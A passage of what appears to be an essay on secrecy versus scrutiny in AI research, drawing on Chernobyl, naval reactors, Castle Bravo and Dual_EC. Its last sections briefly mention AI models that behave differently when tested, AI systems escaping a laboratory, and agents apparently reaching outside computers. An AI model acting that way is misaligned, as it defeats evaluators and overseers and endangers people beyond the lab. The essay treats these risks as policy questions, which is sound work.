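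Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, report that the weapons ministry investigated itself and kept the power ministry's staff out. The day after the accident, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad asked to see the log, but the director had forbidden anyone to show it to him. The official cause was a factory defect. Within days the government approved two more RBMKs for Chernobyl, including the one that later exploded. The paper relies mostly on memoirs because the commission's findings are still unpublished.

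The ministry did pass on a new rule. Operators had to shut the reactor down if the rods left in the core gave less control than 15 fully inserted rods would. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, writes in *How it was* that the staff thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across the core. They didn't know that with few rods inserted, extra steam would raise the power, which would make still more steam. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) confirms that operators didn't understand the rule's importance for safety. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* accuses the designers of knowing the reactor's faults and not warning staff, though the plant has an interest in blaming them.

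Engineers found a second defect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. Most control rods had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the lower core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power there. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because engineers thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Secrecy doesn't explain this failure well, since the right organisations received the warning and ignored it.

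Almost all those conditions occurred at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and the IAEA's advisers think the shutdown was probably the decisive factor. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after Swedish scientists detected the fallout. Documents in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) show that Sweden measured radioactivity in food and restricted some products while Soviet local officials waited for orders. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April and reached more than ten million. In the worst-hit Soviet areas, many children drank contaminated milk, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer.

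In July 1986 the head of the Soviet investigation told the Politburo that RBMKs were "potentially dangerous" by design. The following month, Soviet experts at a meeting in Vienna mainly blamed the operators. They admitted that design flaws had made the accident worse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but said nothing about the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and didn't develop alternatives. Western analysts then couldn't reproduce the explosion in their calculations and suggested the rod effect, which Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987. That year a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years each, but no designer stood trial.

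The IAEA's advisers concluded in 1992 that independent technical review would surely have exposed the reactor's design faults before the Chernobyl accident. In a foreword to their report, the IAEA's director general added that the Soviet Union had failed to act on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, even though they were public.

### Reactors at sea

The US Navy's reactor programme is evidence that secrecy does not always lead to accidents. The state runs it, its designs are classified, and the public sees few details of its operating problems. Its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years since the submarine *Nautilus* sailed in 1955, and the Navy reports no reactor accident in that time. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968. Neither was lost to a reactor accident, although a reactor shutdown may have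 left *Thresher* without the power to surface.

Most people credit the US Navy's reactor safety record to the internal oversight that Admiral Hyman Rickover built over more than thirty years. One office is responsible for every reactor from design to disposal. It belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department, and its director normally serves for eight years, so an admiral who wants a ship at sea quickly can't easily overrule it. Its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters, and crews must report even small faults. Examiners regularly test each ship's crew and can stop a crew that fails the test from running the reactor. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 cited the programme as a model and praised its managers for seeking dissenting opinions and bad news.

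Experts from the civilian nuclear regulator have reviewed the Navy's new designs, although the Navy doesn't need a licence from the regulator. So independent experts have access to the programme, but the public sees little of it.

Luck may also have helped. The world's civil power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with major core damage (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). At that rate, the Navy's 7,000 reactor-years would produce about one such accident, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. The Navy's record is good, but the absence of a meltdown doesn't by itself prove that its reactors are safer than civil ones. A comparison with the Soviet navy is more informative, because it was at least as secretive and had several serious reactor accidents, including a 1985 explosion during refuelling that killed ten people.

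This affects *k*, the danger of secret work relative to company work. *k* could be below 1 for a classified AI laboratory run like the American naval programme, and very high for one run like the Soviet navy. People who propose a state project tend to have the American programme in mind, but Rickover took decades to build it, and he had the authority to delay work he thought unsafe.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

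On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout landed on inhabited islands, and the Americans took about two days to begin evacuating them. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew fell ill and one died that September.

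The US government at first gave the public only brief, reassuring statements. The scale of the accident became clear after the boat reached port and a Japanese newspaper reported the crew's illness. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. More than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

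The warning did lead to action, but it took more than nine years, during which governments exploded over 300 more bombs in the atmosphere. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also helped to produce the treaty. The countries then moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before. This example fits the displacement argument poorly, because the partial ban moved dangerous work out of sight and still made the public safer. The danger was fallout, and most of it stayed underground. An AI system that escaped from a secret laboratory would not be contained in the same way.

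### What visibility costs

Publishing how to do something helps everyone who wants to do it. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about measurements that would help show whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that April, and within days two German scientists wrote to their country's war ministry about the prospect of nuclear explosives. The publication helped to start a race to build them. In 1945 the US government published an official technical history of the Manhattan Project, which also spread useful knowledge. The Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

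Information about a flaw can also help attackers before anyone fixes it. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own version of *Q*. In 2012 an intruder apparently replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one, which would have let anyone who knew the matching secret number read customers' traffic. Juniper disclosed the intrusion in 2015. Shumow and Ferguson had explained the principle publicly in 2007, so the intruder could have learned it from them. Their warning would also have protected Juniper's customers if the company had removed Dual_EC.

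Disclosing an accident usually reveals less than publishing a method, but it can still reveal secrets. Scientists who analysed Castle Bravo's fallout worked out that much of the bomb's power came from splitting ordinary uranium, a secret part of its design. The American government couldn't have both warned the islanders properly and kept every sample of the fallout to itself.

### Who needs to know

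These cases involve three different ways in which scrutiny can make research safer, and they don't all require the same audience:

| | Who has to know | What can usually stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Independent experts with access and enough time | The work itself, from everyone else |
| Holding people to account | Someone able to stop or punish them, and the public if that person won't | The technical methods |
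| Letting others prepare | Everyone at risk, or those who protect them | How the technology works |

Reviewers can usually find errors without involving the general public. A few independent engineers might have been able to expose the RBMK reactor's faults. But publication also brings in reviewers whom officials would not have chosen, or could not legally have chosen, as Skipjack's critics showed. A classified AI laboratory would be severely limited in whom it could choose, because many leading researchers in the United States come from abroad.

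Accountability needs publicity more often. Courts, regulators and legislators can punish people in private, but the Politburo knew about the Chernobyl reactor's design flaws and still let the operators take most of the blame. Experts at NIST knew of questions about the Dual_EC random number generator, but the agency acted only after the scandal became public.

Preparation requires informing the most people but sharing the least technical detail. People in Sverdlovsk needed to know that they had breathed in anthrax, but not how the laboratory had produced it. A government could tell hospitals, power companies or other countries that an AI system had escaped and how to recognise it, without revealing how the system was trained. But the government would have to admit that the laboratory existed, which makes a covert programme worse in this respect than a classified one.

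### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outsiders with access to an AI system can find faults its developer missed, as cryptographers can with a cipher. Amazon's researchers apparently did this with Anthropic's models in June. But a claim to have broken a cipher is easy to check, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe. METR thought much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. AI research is also harder to repeat, since anyone with a computer could experiment with Skipjack but a large training run takes thousands of chips. Outside evaluators therefore need access to a developer's systems and records more than cryptographers did, and published papers are a poorer substitute.

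People in the nuclear cases were under pressure similar to that in AI research. The Leningrad shift was trying to meet an electricity target, much as an AI developer might hurry to stay ahead of a rival. But a reactor is easier to oversee than an AI model. The Navy could study a few designs for decades, and a reactor behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. Leading AI models change every few months, and some can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Recursive self-improvement would make both problems worse, because AI systems would change the design faster than people could examine it.

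Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident without Soviet cooperation because radioactive dust crossed borders. A failed AI experiment in an isolated data centre releases nothing into the air that other countries could measure. Outsiders would therefore depend more on a warning from someone inside the laboratory, since they may see no sign of trouble until a system reaches other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

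AI research also moves faster. More than ten years passed between the accidents at Leningrad and Chernobyl, and six between the public warning about Dual_EC and the scandal, yet even that wasn't enough time for the people responsible to act. If RSI shortened the gap between a first warning and a disaster to months, an independent reviewer who could halt an experiment immediately would be more useful than a public campaign that took nine years to succeed. Engineers could study Chernobyl and modify the remaining RBMKs because the accident left the rest of the world intact. People who expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone think no one would be left to learn from the disaster.
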